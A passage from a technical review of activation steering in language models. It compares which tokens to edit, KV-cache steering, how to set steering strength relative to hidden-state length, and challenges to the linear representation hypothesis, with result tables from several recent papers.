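| Last prompt token | P5 | G1, G2 | direct |
| Every prompt token | P1–P5 | G1, G2 | direct |
| Every generated token | G1, G2 | none | none |
| All tokens | P1–P5, G1, G2 | none | direct |

An edit after layer 10 affects only the layers above it, so an edited token's keys and values change from layer 11 upwards. Editing only the generated tokens can't affect the first one, G1, because the model predicts it from the last prompt token, P5. Steering G1 as well requires editing P5.

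An edit to the prompt persists because the altered keys and values stay in the cache for the rest of the answer, but their influence can shrink as more tokens share the attention. If an attention head in layer 11 spread its weight evenly, and only P5 were edited, G1 would receive a sixth of the change in P5's value, because six tokens share the weight. G2 would receive a seventh, and the 500th token of the text a five-hundredth. Real heads spread their weight far less evenly, so an edited token can keep more influence than this. Subramani and colleagues' optimised vectors reproduced sentences almost perfectly when added only at the first token.

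If every token is edited, G1 and every token after it get αv directly and also receive the full change in value from the tokens they attend to. Attention weights add up to one, so in this simple picture a head passes on no more of the change in a long text than in a short one. But every layer above the edit can pass on some of the change, and each word chosen under steering becomes input for the next. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) argues that small changes can compound in this way until they damage the text, though it doesn't measure the build-up. A constant edit also strongly changes tokens that a written instruction would barely affect.

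### A few prompt tokens or the whole sequence

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, has the most direct comparison of positions. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, the researchers trained vectors for ten AxBench concepts per model, learning the direction and the strength together for each choice of tokens. The requests averaged 13 to 21 tokens. These are the best overall scores, which combine presence of the concept, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2:

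| Tokens edited | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four of the prompt | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Last four of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| First two and last two | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| Every prompt token | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

In all three models, editing every prompt token made the concept most prominent in the answers. In Qwen2.5-32B, the score for the concept alone was 1.58, compared with 1.27 when the edit continued through the answer. So a concept can appear in an answer without any edit to the generated tokens. But the overall score was the lowest of the five, because the answers addressed the request poorly.

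Editing only the first tokens is a weak option. In a chat model they are formatting markers, and later tokens attend little to most of them. They also come before the user's request and can't depend on it, so an edit there produces the same keys and values whatever the user asks. The last tokens of the prompt come just before the answer and affect it strongly.

These scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from only ten concepts and a search over many settings. On a larger test, with 500 concepts for the Gemma models and 100 for Qwen, the vector for the first two and last two tokens still beat the vector for all tokens, but by only 0.02 to 0.04 in the Gemma models, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 in Qwen.

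The difference was much larger when the researchers steered the models towards a concept while they solved school mathematics problems. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Condition | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Concept requested in the prompt | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 |
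| Vector at all tokens | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Vector at all tokens, half strength | 33.6 | 75.2 | 82.0 |

The choice of tokens seems to matter apart from the total size of the change. Halving the strength of the all-token vector recovered most of the lost accuracy in the two larger models, but it also removed most of the steering on requests that told the model to avoid the concept. In Gemma-2-9B, the steering score on these requests fell from 0.79 at full strength to 0.12 at half strength, while the four-token vector scored 0.58. At 80% strength, the all-token vector did worse than the four-token vector on both mathematics and steering in all three models.

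The same mathematics problems also show a weakness of editing so few tokens. Five worked examples preceded each problem, making the prompts about 1,000 tokens long. On a scale from 0 to 2, the four-token vector's concept score was only 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.51 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.18 and 0.96 for the all-token vector. These results are consistent with four altered entries losing influence among a thousand others. In Qwen2.5-32B, however, both vectors scored 1.02, so editing four tokens can apparently still be enough in a larger model.

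It is unclear how far this applies to vectors made from auxiliary prompts, because each vector here was trained for the token positions where it was applied. For the same concept, the vectors trained for four tokens and for all tokens had cosine similarities below 0.25. A difference-in-means vector that works when applied at every token may have little effect when applied at only four.

### Prompt-only and continuous edits on other tasks

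In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared two timings on tasks that aim for a preferred kind of answer rather than a concept. Their "prefill" mode edits only the prompt tokens, while "all" also edits the tokens of the answer. They edited the outputs of eight attention heads, just before the output matrix, and learned the edits from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They also defined a diagnostic mode that edits only the last prompt token.

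The tasks include questions with a supplied passage that contradicts what the model learned in training, where the model should follow the passage. Another task is summarising forum posts, scored by how often a judge model preferred the summary to a human's. All figures are percentages:

| Measure | Model | No edit | Prompt only | Prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output contains the right answer | Llama-3-8B | 59.42 | 82.52 | 81.93 |
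| Output is exactly the right answer | Llama-3-8B | 3.71 | 64.65 | 0.00 |
| Output contains the right answer | Qwen2-7B | 39.26 | 66.75 | 82.96 |
| Output is exactly the right answer | Qwen2-7B | 0.15 | 24.95 | 16.31 |
| Summary preferred to the human's | GPT-J-6B | 44.43 | 52.83 | 61.72 |
| Summary preferred to the human's | LION-Llama-3-8B | 71.39 | 82.81 | 79.10 |

Llama-3-8B scored zero on exact match under continuous editing, although its outputs usually contained the right answer. For a question whose answer was "Jane Conrad", it wrote "Jane Conrad, a social worker and activist", which fails exact match because of the extra words. Perhaps the continuous edit interfered with stopping because it was still applied at the point where the answer should have ended, whereas the prompt-only edit was not.

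Neither timing was better overall. Continuous editing was clearly better for GPT-J's summaries and for finding the answer with Qwen2-7B, while prompt-only editing was better for short, exact answers. Since Zhang and colleagues trained the two modes separately, some of the differences may come from the training.

Prompt-only editing does worst on their film-review task. GPT-2-large continued a review from its first two to eight tokens, writing up to 256 more, and a classifier scored the sentiment from −1 to 1. In a version of the model that already had preference training, continuous editing at a moderate strength raised the score from 0.86 to about 0.95, while prompt-only editing barely changed it. Such a short prompt provides few stored keys and values to alter, and those from the continuation soon outnumber them.

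### Changing the cache once

Belitsky and colleagues leave the hidden states of the prompt alone and edit the stored keys and values themselves. They used this mainly to make small models reason step by step:

1. Write pairs of prompts that contain the same worked examples and end in the same question. The examples in the positive prompt include the reasoning, and those in the negative prompt give only the answers.
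2. Run both prompts and record the last token's keys and values at every layer. Average the differences over all pairs.
3. Run the main prompt as usual, which fills the cache.
4. At every layer, add a multiple of the average differences to the stored keys and values of one token, then generate the answer without further edits.

By step 4, the edited token has already gone through all the layers, so the edit comes too late to change the prediction made at that token. Belitsky and colleagues therefore put a neutral token, such as a line break, after the edited token. The neutral token attends to the edited entry, and the model picks the first word of the answer from the neutral token's output.

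Adding difference vectors at every layer counts the same change repeatedly. Cache steering avoids this at the edited token because the stored entries don't pass through any more layers, so changing the entry at layer 5 doesn't change the one at layer 6.

The single edit to the cache had a lasting effect. Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B's answers grew from 156 to 297 tokens, compared with 175 when the prompt included "Let's think step by step". The edited cache may not account for the whole increase, since a model that has begun to reason in steps tends to continue from its own text. Restoring the original cache after the first twenty words would show how much the edit contributes from then on.

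Cache steering gave more correct answers than contrastive activation addition in 19 of 24 combinations of model and question set, and more than the step-by-step instruction in 13. The comparison with activation addition doesn't isolate the effect of when the change is made, because activation addition changed one layer at every generated token, cache steering changed all layers at one token, and Belitsky and colleagues tuned the two methods separately. Cache steering's advantage in speed is clearer. On a single question, each token took about 10 milliseconds with cache steering, the same as with no steering, and about 15 with activation addition.

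A single edit can also damage fluency. Belitsky and colleagues made vectors for five styles of reasoning and tried each on 20 questions in SmolLM2-360M, a very small model. The intended style appeared in 95% of answers for numbered steps and for if-then chains, 90% for analogies, and only 35% for a style that states a strategy and then carries it out. All the answers for that last style began with "Strategy:", but about half then repeated the word in a loop. Belitsky and colleagues suspect the strength, which they had not tuned for each style, was too high. Editing only once removes one cause of such loops, but the edit can still be too strong.

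### Swapping the state of an added token

Patching the last prompt token discards the information it held. *StateSwap* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) avoids this by adding a new token to the end of the prompt. This token did not appear in training, so it has no meaning of its own, but it can attend to every token before it.

They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once for the correct options and once for the wrong ones, and padded the instructions to equal length. Each prompt served as the auxiliary prompt for the other. While the model read one prompt, they replaced the new token's hidden states with those from the other, in layers 11–20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layers 21–40 of GLM-4-9B. They made no edits while the model answered.

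Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points in all eight comparisons of model, question set and wording. On 1,015 Chinese medical questions, Qwen rose from 77.1% to 80.3% when asked for the correct options and from 74.4% to 77.5% when asked for the wrong ones. The overlap between the questions it got right under the two wordings grew from 78.1% to 81.6%.

Swapping helps in both directions, more likely because it lets the model combine the two framings than because one framing produces a better state. The rest of the prompt still carries the original framing, and if one state were simply better, replacing it with the other should have lowered accuracy. Voting can also combine the framings, without changing the hidden states. On the medical questions, a vote over both unswapped framings scored 80.2% in Qwen and 78.9% in GLM, about as good as the swapped runs or better. A vote over the swapped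 runs scored another 1.4 points higher in Qwen and 0.6 in GLM.

The position of the swap mattered a great deal. Swapping at the new token gave answers with a median similarity of 0.88 to the originals, while swapping at the last ordinary token of the question left most answers nearly unchanged, with a median similarity of 0.98. When Gao and colleagues moved the new token in front of the answer options or the whole question, more than 95% of the outputs were incoherent or unusable. They conclude that the token must come after the full question. An unfamiliar token in the middle of a prompt might do some harm by itself, and running those prompts without a swap would show how much.

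### Choosing tokens for a given aim

Changing the hidden states at a few prompt tokens can be enough to set a topic, if those include the last tokens. The AxBench results support this for trained vectors and short requests, and Turner and colleagues' wedding vector also worked when added at one place. The edit probably has to continue into the answer when the prompt is long and the model is small.

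There is less evidence on holding a style through a long answer, because most of these tests generate at most a few hundred tokens. Continuous editing is safer when the prompt is very short, as in the film reviews. A style that shows in the text itself, such as numbered steps, may need only an edit at the start because the model continues the pattern. For a style with no such pattern, Heyman and Vandeputte's per-token strength is a reasonable compromise, since it lets the edit continue but can switch it off at some tokens.

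A model generates no tokens when it is used only to produce a single vector, such as a sentence embedding, so the effects of an edit can't build up over an answer. The edit has to be at the token that supplies the vector or at an earlier one. Editing the last token can remove information from the embedding, but attention can restore it in later layers, which is a reason to repeat the removal through to the last layer, as the method for removing a text's language does. Information that the whole text should use has to come before the text, as in Token Prepending.

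## How does the effect change with the strength of the intervention?

Anyone steering a model has to choose a strength α, as well as a layer and a set of tokens. If α is too small, nothing visible happens, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a rapid loss of coherence in Qwen3.5-27B with difference-in-means vectors added at layers 0 to 15. The share of answers that a judge model scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence fell from 20% at α = 3 to 1% at α = 5. These values of α don't carry over to other models, or even to other layers of the same model.

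### Strength relative to the hidden state

The effect of αv depends on its length relative to that of the hidden state. According to *Selective Steering* (2026), hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B lengthen rapidly in the early layers and again near the output. Their length also varies from text to text. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports much more variation in Gemma-2-9B than in Llama and Qwen models.

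Steering vectors differ in length too. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, vectors from linear probes needed an α about 20 times larger than difference-in-means vectors in Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B. In Llama-3.2-3B, the probe vectors needed less than a twentieth of the α they needed in the other two models. The paper didn't rescale the vectors to a common length, so differences in length may explain much of these gaps.

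A relative strength removes both problems:

h' = h + α‖h‖v̂

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state, and v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. Setting α to 0.5 now adds a vector half as long as the hidden state, at any layer of any model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to compare three models on one scale. Raj's η is nearly the same quantity, but it uses the average length at a layer instead of each token's own.

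### How far the vector turns the hidden state

Each block normalises its input, so the next block responds to the direction of the edited state, not its length. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes how RMSNorm, a common kind of normalisation, scales every hidden state onto a sphere of fixed radius, apart from a learned rescaling of each number.

Suppose that v̂ is at right angles to h, and measure everything in units of ‖h‖. The edited state then has a part of size 1 along h and a part of size α along v̂. By Pythagoras its length is √(1 + α²), and it points arctan(α) away from h. Normalisation divides both parts by that length:

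| Relative strength α | Angle turned | Original content after normalisation | Steering vector after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 76° | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 83° | 0.12 | 0.99 |

As α increases, the effect of steering levels off, but the original content keeps shrinking. At α = 0.5, the steering vector's part is already 0.45, and the original content has lost only 11% of its size. Raising α from 4 to 8 adds only 0.02 to the steering vector's part and halves what is left of the original. The original content includes the question and the words written so far, so as this content shrinks, the answer drifts off the subject. The remaining vector is almost the same at every edited token, so the model is likely to keep predicting the same words.

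Later blocks can't easily make up for this because their updates are still of roughly ordinary size, so they can do less to change the direction of a hidden state that has become four times as long.

The right angle between v̂ and h is a simplification. At a relative strength of 1, the state turns by 30 degrees if v̂ is 60 degrees from h, and by 60 degrees if v̂ is 120 degrees from h. A fixed relative strength can therefore turn the states of some tokens twice as far as those of others.

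### Very strong steering

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) shows that when the steering vector v is added at every token, the prompt loses its influence on the output as α grows without limit. The later layers' updates stay bounded because each block normalises its input, while αv keeps growing. The final word scores therefore approach those the model would compute from the normalised steering vector alone. At α = 200, the most probable next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for a joy vector, and "algebra" and "geometric" for a mathematics vector.

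For moderate strengths, they analysed a much simpler model in which the steering vector adds directly to the word scores. Here is a case with three words. Let "the" start with a probability of 89%, "good" with 10% and "joyful" with 1%, and let steering add 0, α and 2α to their scores. The probabilities become:

| α | the | good | joyful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 41% | 34% | 25% |
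| 4 | 2% | 15% | 82% |

As the strength increases, the probability of "good" rises and then falls, because the probability of "joyful" grows faster and the probabilities have to add up to one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most words follow this pattern in their model, and that words belonging to the target concept peak at higher strengths than other words. The same vector can therefore raise the probability of different words at different strengths. A few words never peak, and together they end up with all the probability.

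In the same model, the target concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found roughly this shape when they steered real models towards concepts such as joy, evil and depression, using a judge model to detect the concept in the answers. In some cases, though, a punctuation mark became the most probable token at some strengths, and the output degenerated before the concept could dominate.

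They also derived that any steering makes a well-trained model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Near α = 0, the increase in loss grows with α², so a small strength raises the loss very little, and doubling that strength roughly quadruples the increase. Tests on a million tokens of web text confirmed this U-shape around zero. The loss levelled off at large strengths, where the output no longer depended on the text.

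### Three meanings of "scaling factor"

Papers use the term "scaling factor" for three different quantities:

- **The size of an added vector.** This is α in h + αv. A larger α both turns the hidden state and usually lengthens it.
- **The multiplier of a replacement.** This is the α by which Cheng and colleagues multiply the contrast vector in Contrastive Prompting. A larger α leaves the replacement's direction unchanged and only makes it count for more against the rest of the residual stream. The best values for sentence embeddings are therefore not comparable with relative strengths.
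- **A restored length.** Rescaling the edited vector to its original length keeps the turn and undoes the lengthening.

*Angular Steering* (2025) argues that edits should preserve a hidden state's length, since the next normalisation discards the length anyway. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this idea on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using difference-in-means vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They edited the hidden state of every token, three quarters of the way through the layers.

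Part of the argument held up. Linear probes detected the concepts about as well from normalised hidden states as from the originals, while probes given only the length of the hidden states performed near chance, so the concepts were evidently encoded in the direction of the hidden states.

The length of the hidden state still affected the quality of the text. Aparin and Gaintseva turned each hidden state until its cosine similarity with the steering vector reached a target, then either restored the original length or left the state longer, as addition would. At a target of 0.7, restoring the length raised perplexity much more than leaving the state longer. Making the restored state 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the measured effect on the concept by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

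Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a hidden state of fixed length has limited room, so a strong concept crowds out other information. A more mechanical explanation is that turning a state toward the steering vector and restoring its length shrinks the content at right angles to the vector, while later layers keep adding updates of the usual size to the residual stream. At a similarity of 0.7, that content shrinks to about 0.71 of the restored length. Plain addition leaves it at full size. But neither explanation fits their finding that restoring the length made little difference when they added the same vector to every token, instead of giving each token its own target.

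### Which strengths work best?

Xenos and colleagues tried relative strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Their main aim was a steering vector without the unwanted topic or style that a difference in means can pick up. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), works as follows:

1. Collect hidden states for many concepts and compute each concept's average.
2. Average those averages to get a common centre, and subtract the centre from the target concept's average. This gives a first steering vector.
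3. Find the directions in which the target's hidden states lie far from the centre and the other concepts' states don't.
4. Keep only the part of the first vector that lies along these directions.

For step 3, CCS computes a matrix S for each concept, which records how far its states lie from the centre in every direction. It then takes the leading eigenvectors of

S(target) − r × the average S of the other concepts,

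where r sets how heavily to penalise directions that other concepts share. Suppose a hidden state has one number for the concept and one for the topic, and ignore any correlation between them. The target's average squared distance from the centre is 10 in the concept number and 6 in the topic number, and for the other concepts it is 1 and 8. With r = 1 the differences are 9 and −2, so CCS keeps the concept number and drops the topic. A first vector of (3, 2) becomes (3, 0).

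To test this, Xenos and colleagues built vectors for ten AxBench concepts from examples, about 90% of which came from a single topic. The unfiltered vector from step 2 had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction, and its steering score was 46% lower than with balanced examples. The CCS vector had a similarity of only 0.07, and its score fell by 12%.

On 50 AxBench concepts in each of three models, the best strength for CCS was between 0.5 and 0.8 in 114 of the 150 cases. If the steering vectors are roughly at right angles to the hidden states, these strengths turn the hidden states by 27 to 39 degrees and leave the original content at 89% to 78% of its size. This range therefore adds a large contribution from the steering vector while removing little of the original content.

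The chosen strength varied far more for ordinary difference-in-means vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.1 to 1, and for 16 of the 50 concepts it was 0.1, the weakest setting other than zero. Stronger steering with these vectors probably damaged the text without bringing out the concept. The best strength can be uncertain even for CCS. On TruthfulQA in Gemma-2-9B, it was 0.4 for one half of the questions and 0.8 for the other.

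CCS scored higher than the six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In Gemma-2-9B, its AxBench score was 0.84, compared with 0.48 for the difference in means and 1.03 for an instruction in the prompt. Instructions scored higher than CCS on AxBench in all three models, but lower on truthfulness, personality and emotion. The scores are a little optimistic for every steering method, since Xenos and colleagues chose the steering strength on the same prompts they used for scoring.

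A strength that suits a single answer may be too high for a conversation. Xenos and colleagues chose the settings for Qwen3-8B using the first answer, then kept them as the conversation continued for 20 turns. With the difference in means, the share of fluent replies fell from 65% to 13%, and the model got stuck in repetition loops. With CCS, the share fell from 98% to 83%. The model's earlier steered replies remain in its context, so any damage can build up.

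### Predicting whether a strength will work

Finding a strength by trial and error requires generating and judging a full answer at each setting. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* measures how much this search matters. Its dataset has 1.4 million steered answers, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts, three small models and up to 45 strengths. A judge model labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer addresses the prompt).

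In every model, the success rate rose and then fell as the strength increased. The range of useful strengths depended more on the concept than on the prompt. Some concepts went from under-steered to over-steered within a narrow band, while others could be steered well at a broad range of strengths. Across all the strengths tried, difference-in-means vectors succeeded 16% to 22% of the time overall, but only 9% to 12% for surface features such as emojis or capital letters.

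The researchers then trained a classifier, SteerBoost, to predict the label from the first few tokens of an answer. The model writes up to six tokens with steering, then processes the same tokens without it. SteerBoost compares the two sets of hidden states at several layers. Its inputs include how closely the steered state aligns with the steering vector, how much of the change still points that way in later layers, and how both measures vary from token to token.

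For difference-in-means vectors, SteerBoost reached a macro-F1 of about 0.8 on new combinations of familiar concepts and prompts, and about 0.7 on new concepts. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Each F1 score combines the share of predictions of that label that are right with the share of its true cases that the classifier finds. SteerBoost recognised over-steering best, finding 87% to 93% of cases. Its most common mistake was to label a success as under-steered.

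A classifier that received only the intervention's strength and the vector's length scored 0.52 to 0.64 on new concepts. Using the hidden states raised the score by 0.08 to 0.17. The direction of the change was more informative than its size, which fits the calculation with angles.

SteerBoost is most useful for deciding which steering strengths to try first. It ranks the possible strengths, and the model writes full answers at the most promising ones until a judge accepts an answer. With up to 20 attempts, this found a working strength in about 98% of the cases that an exhaustive search could solve, while generating about 11% as many tokens. It used about 40% as many tokens as a search that starts from the weakest strength and stops at the first success. The test covered only two kinds of steering vector and models of up to 3 billion parameters.

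### Limiting the change in the model's predictions

Two vectors of equal length can change the next-word probabilities by very different amounts, so length is a poor measure of how much a vector disturbs the model. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalise the change in probabilities instead. Their method, MISVO, searches for vectors that raise a reward, such as a preference model's score, and adds them to the hidden states just before the matrix that converts them into vocabulary scores. It doesn't use an auxiliary prompt.

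Multiplying a steering vector u by that matrix W gives the change in every word's score. Entesari and colleagues measure the resulting disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For small vectors,

KL ≈ ½ × the variance of the score changes,

where each word counts in proportion to its original probability. Take two words with a probability of 50% each. Raising both scores by 3 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the variance is 0. Raising one score by 0.2 and lowering the other by 0.2 gives a variance of 0.04 and an estimate of 0.02, very close to the exact value of 0.0196. With changes of 1 instead of 0.2 the estimate is 0.5 and the exact value 0.33, so the formula is reliable only for gentle steering.

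MISVO starts with a separate zero vector for each position in the answer. In each round, the model writes 16 or 32 answers, and a reward model or a set of program tests scores them. MISVO then moves the vectors towards the words of the better answers and subtracts the penalty's contribution. After 16 or 32 rounds, it returns the best answer found. The natural comparison is the best of the same number of answers written without steering.

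Entesari and colleagues report that MISVO had the highest average reward in six of seven settings, including one tie with unsteered sampling. The gains are moderate. On programming problems, the share of tests passed rose from 70.3% to 73.9% in a model with 1.2 billion parameters and from 73.9% to 76.1% in Gemma3-4B, but stayed at 73.3% in Llama-3-8B.

A separate test on 100 prompts with the 1.2-billion-parameter model measured the disturbance directly:

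| Method | Reward | Length of the vectors | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 unsteered answers | 8.89 | – | – |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162 |
| Steering with a penalty on length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 48 |

MISVO's vectors were 28% shorter than those from steering without a penalty, but they changed the probabilities 71% less. The result for the length penalty is less conclusive, because that penalty was evidently so heavy that the vectors had almost no effect. A lighter one might have earned a higher reward. The same reward model guided the search and scored the results, so part of the gain in reward may come from exploiting that model's quirks.

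### Comparing methods at equal coherence

The problem with the length penalty arises whenever researchers compare methods at a single setting. Suppose that they test two steering vectors at the same α, and score the answers from 0 to 100:

| | Concept | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Vector A, α = 0.3 | 60 | 90 |
| Vector B, α = 0.3 | 40 | 96 |
| Vector B, α = 0.6 | 70 | 90 |

A looks better than B at α = 0.3, but B can go up to 0.6 before its answers become as incoherent as A's are at 0.3, and it then expresses the concept more strongly. Some methods can't be compared at equal α because they have no α. They may instead rotate the hidden state by an angle or move it part of the way towards a target.

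It is fairer to sweep each method over its own settings, discard settings whose output falls below a minimum coherence, and compare the strongest effects that remain. Heyman and Vandeputte did this, using the coherence of prompted answers as the minimum. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend choosing a strength in a similar way, by finding the point where the output starts to degenerate and then searching lower strengths for the strongest effect within a fixed loss of quality.

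The choice of minimum score can change which method performs best, so it is worth trying several minimums. Xenos and colleagues did this, requiring both the fluency score and the score for keeping to the task to meet the minimum. The table gives the average percentage gain over the unsteered models. The Linear-AcT method transforms hidden states at several layers.

| Method | Emotions, minimum 75 | Emotions, minimum 90 | Personality, minimum 75 | Personality, minimum 90 |
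|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 274 | 180 | 22 | 18 |
| Linear-AcT | 161 | 158 | 24 | 25 |
| CCS | 340 | 276 | 33 | 17 |

For emotions, CCS leads at both levels. For personality traits, it ranks first at one level and last at the other, although the comparison at 90 is uneven because Linear-AcT had no acceptable setting for one of the five traits in Gemma-2-9B. Its average there covers only four traits, while CCS had an acceptable setting for all five.

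The result also depends on how one measures coherence. Perplexity can miss repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found low perplexity in strongly steered Gemma-3 models whose output had collapsed into repeated tokens. Judge models can also rate fluency lower than people do. In a study by Xenos and colleagues, human raters gave 77% of 296 answers the top score for fluency, while the judge model gave most of them the middle score. The raters and the judge model still ranked the five methods in the same order on the overall score. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracks several quantities at every strength, including how improbable the answer is under the unsteered model and how long it is. A sudden change in length can reveal a breakdown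 that doesn't show up in an average fluency score.

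## Does a steering vector stand for one concept, and does it work on new inputs?

Searching for the best strength α makes sense only if a larger α brings out more of the same quality. Using the vector afterwards also requires that it work on new inputs. Researchers have found exceptions to both conditions.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for adding αv is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in its hidden states. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah gives this idea two parts. Combination is addition, so the hidden state for informal feedback contains a vector for "informal" plus a vector for "feedback". Intensity is length, so a text that only hints at Monday has a shorter "Monday" part than one that names the day. In symbols,

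h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

where each w is the direction of one concept and each x is how strongly that concept is present. Adding αw₁ changes x₁ to x₁ + α and leaves the rest alone, which is just what someone steering a model wants.

A concept may need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that models arrange some concepts, such as the days of the week, in a circle. Moving a hidden state around such a circle changed the model's answers as expected on sums that wrap around, such as counting two days on from Sunday. Olah thinks that most research on models' internals could adapt to circles with little change, but that many basic questions would reopen if concepts did not combine by addition or vary in strength by scaling.

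Most of the evidence for the linear representation hypothesis comes from steering and probes. Adding a "weddings" vector makes a model write about weddings, and probes, each a weighted sum of a hidden state's numbers, can detect many concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch) proves that two formal versions of the hypothesis connect to steering and probing. But steering and probing support different claims. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the claim that a model stores concepts linearly from the claim that a linear function can read them. Neither claim implies that the model's own later layers read a concept the way a probe does.

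### One direction for four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges both parts of Olah's definition with vectors trained on ordinary language models. In one experiment, Hewitt trained a single direction v together with four strengths α. At each strength, αv steers the model to do one of four tasks, such as answering with negative sentiment, and not the other three. If a vector's length represented the intensity of a concept, a larger α would produce more of the same behaviour, not a different one.

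In the other experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors, each of which steers well for its own task, but whose sum steers for a third, unrelated task. If adding the vectors combined their effects, the sum should have produced both original behaviours at once.

A single feed-forward block can already behave like this. Suppose that steering changes two numbers in the hidden state, x and y, which both start at 0, and that the block turns them into three outputs:

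- task 1: max(0, x − y)
- task 2: max(0, y − x)
- task 3: max(0, x + y − 1)

The vector (1, 0) gives outputs of 1, 0 and 0 for tasks 1, 2 and 3, so it steers only for task 1. The vector (0, 1) gives 0, 1 and 0, which steers only for task 2. But their sum, (1, 1), gives 0, 0 and 1, which steers only for task 3. Neurons that switch on at different thresholds can also make one direction have different effects at different strengths. In all these cases the residual stream adds vectors exactly, but the blocks that read from it can process the sum non-linearly.

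### Are vectors made from prompts more natural?

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. Gradient descent can adjust every number in a vector to meet the stated goal, so it may find combinations that no text would produce. A difference in means at least comes from hidden states the model had while reading real text.

Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to call differences between prompts more natural than trained vectors. Trained vectors steer better and preserve text quality better, and an average of hidden states in thousands of dimensions is an odd object too. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples.

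The point about better steering is a weak reply to the objection. A trained vector might steer better precisely because training found something that text doesn't produce. On AxBench, difference in means was the best method for detecting concepts but steered much worse than the best trained vectors, so a vector can be typical of a concept without being good at producing it. The point about averages is stronger, because the mean of many hidden states needn't resemble any one of them, and Mishra and colleagues proved that a steered state almost surely matches no state that a prompt could produce.

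A definition of the kind Hewitt asks for may be possible. A vector could count as natural if the text-writing model of De Schamphelaere and colleagues can produce texts whose hidden states point along it, and if those texts share a recognisable subject. Most of their difference-in-means vectors passed a version of this test. Running the same test on Hewitt's four-task direction would show whether it fails.

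Until someone does this, Hewitt's experiments are best read as proof that such directions exist. They don't establish how often a vector made from prompts behaves this way, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. They do show that "adding v produced the behaviour" doesn't imply "v is the model's direction for that behaviour", because by that test the four-task direction would get four different labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) draws a compatible conclusion from the literature, that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a particular model, place in the model, definition of the concept and dataset. A claim about a vector made from prompts would also need to specify the range of strengths.

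### Different vectors with the same effect

Hewitt's result is about one vector with several effects. Several vectors can also have the same effect, so we can't tell from a vector's success which direction the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, try to prove that this is always so.

Their argument starts from small changes. Let J be the matrix that gives how much each word's score changes when each number in the hidden state changes slightly. Adding αv then changes the scores by about αJv. If there is a vector u that the later layers ignore, so that Ju = 0, then

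J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv.

If changes along a direction u don't affect the later layers, adding any multiple of u to a steering vector v doesn't change its effect. For example, if a hidden state has three numbers and the later layers don't use the third, the steering vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 7) have the same effect.

The algebra is right, but the proof relies on directions that leave the model's output unchanged, and it assumes these are the same for every prompt. J depends on the hidden state, so a direction that has no effect in one context may matter in another. The shape of J doesn't guarantee that such directions exist either, since the model scores far more words than there are numbers in a hidden state.

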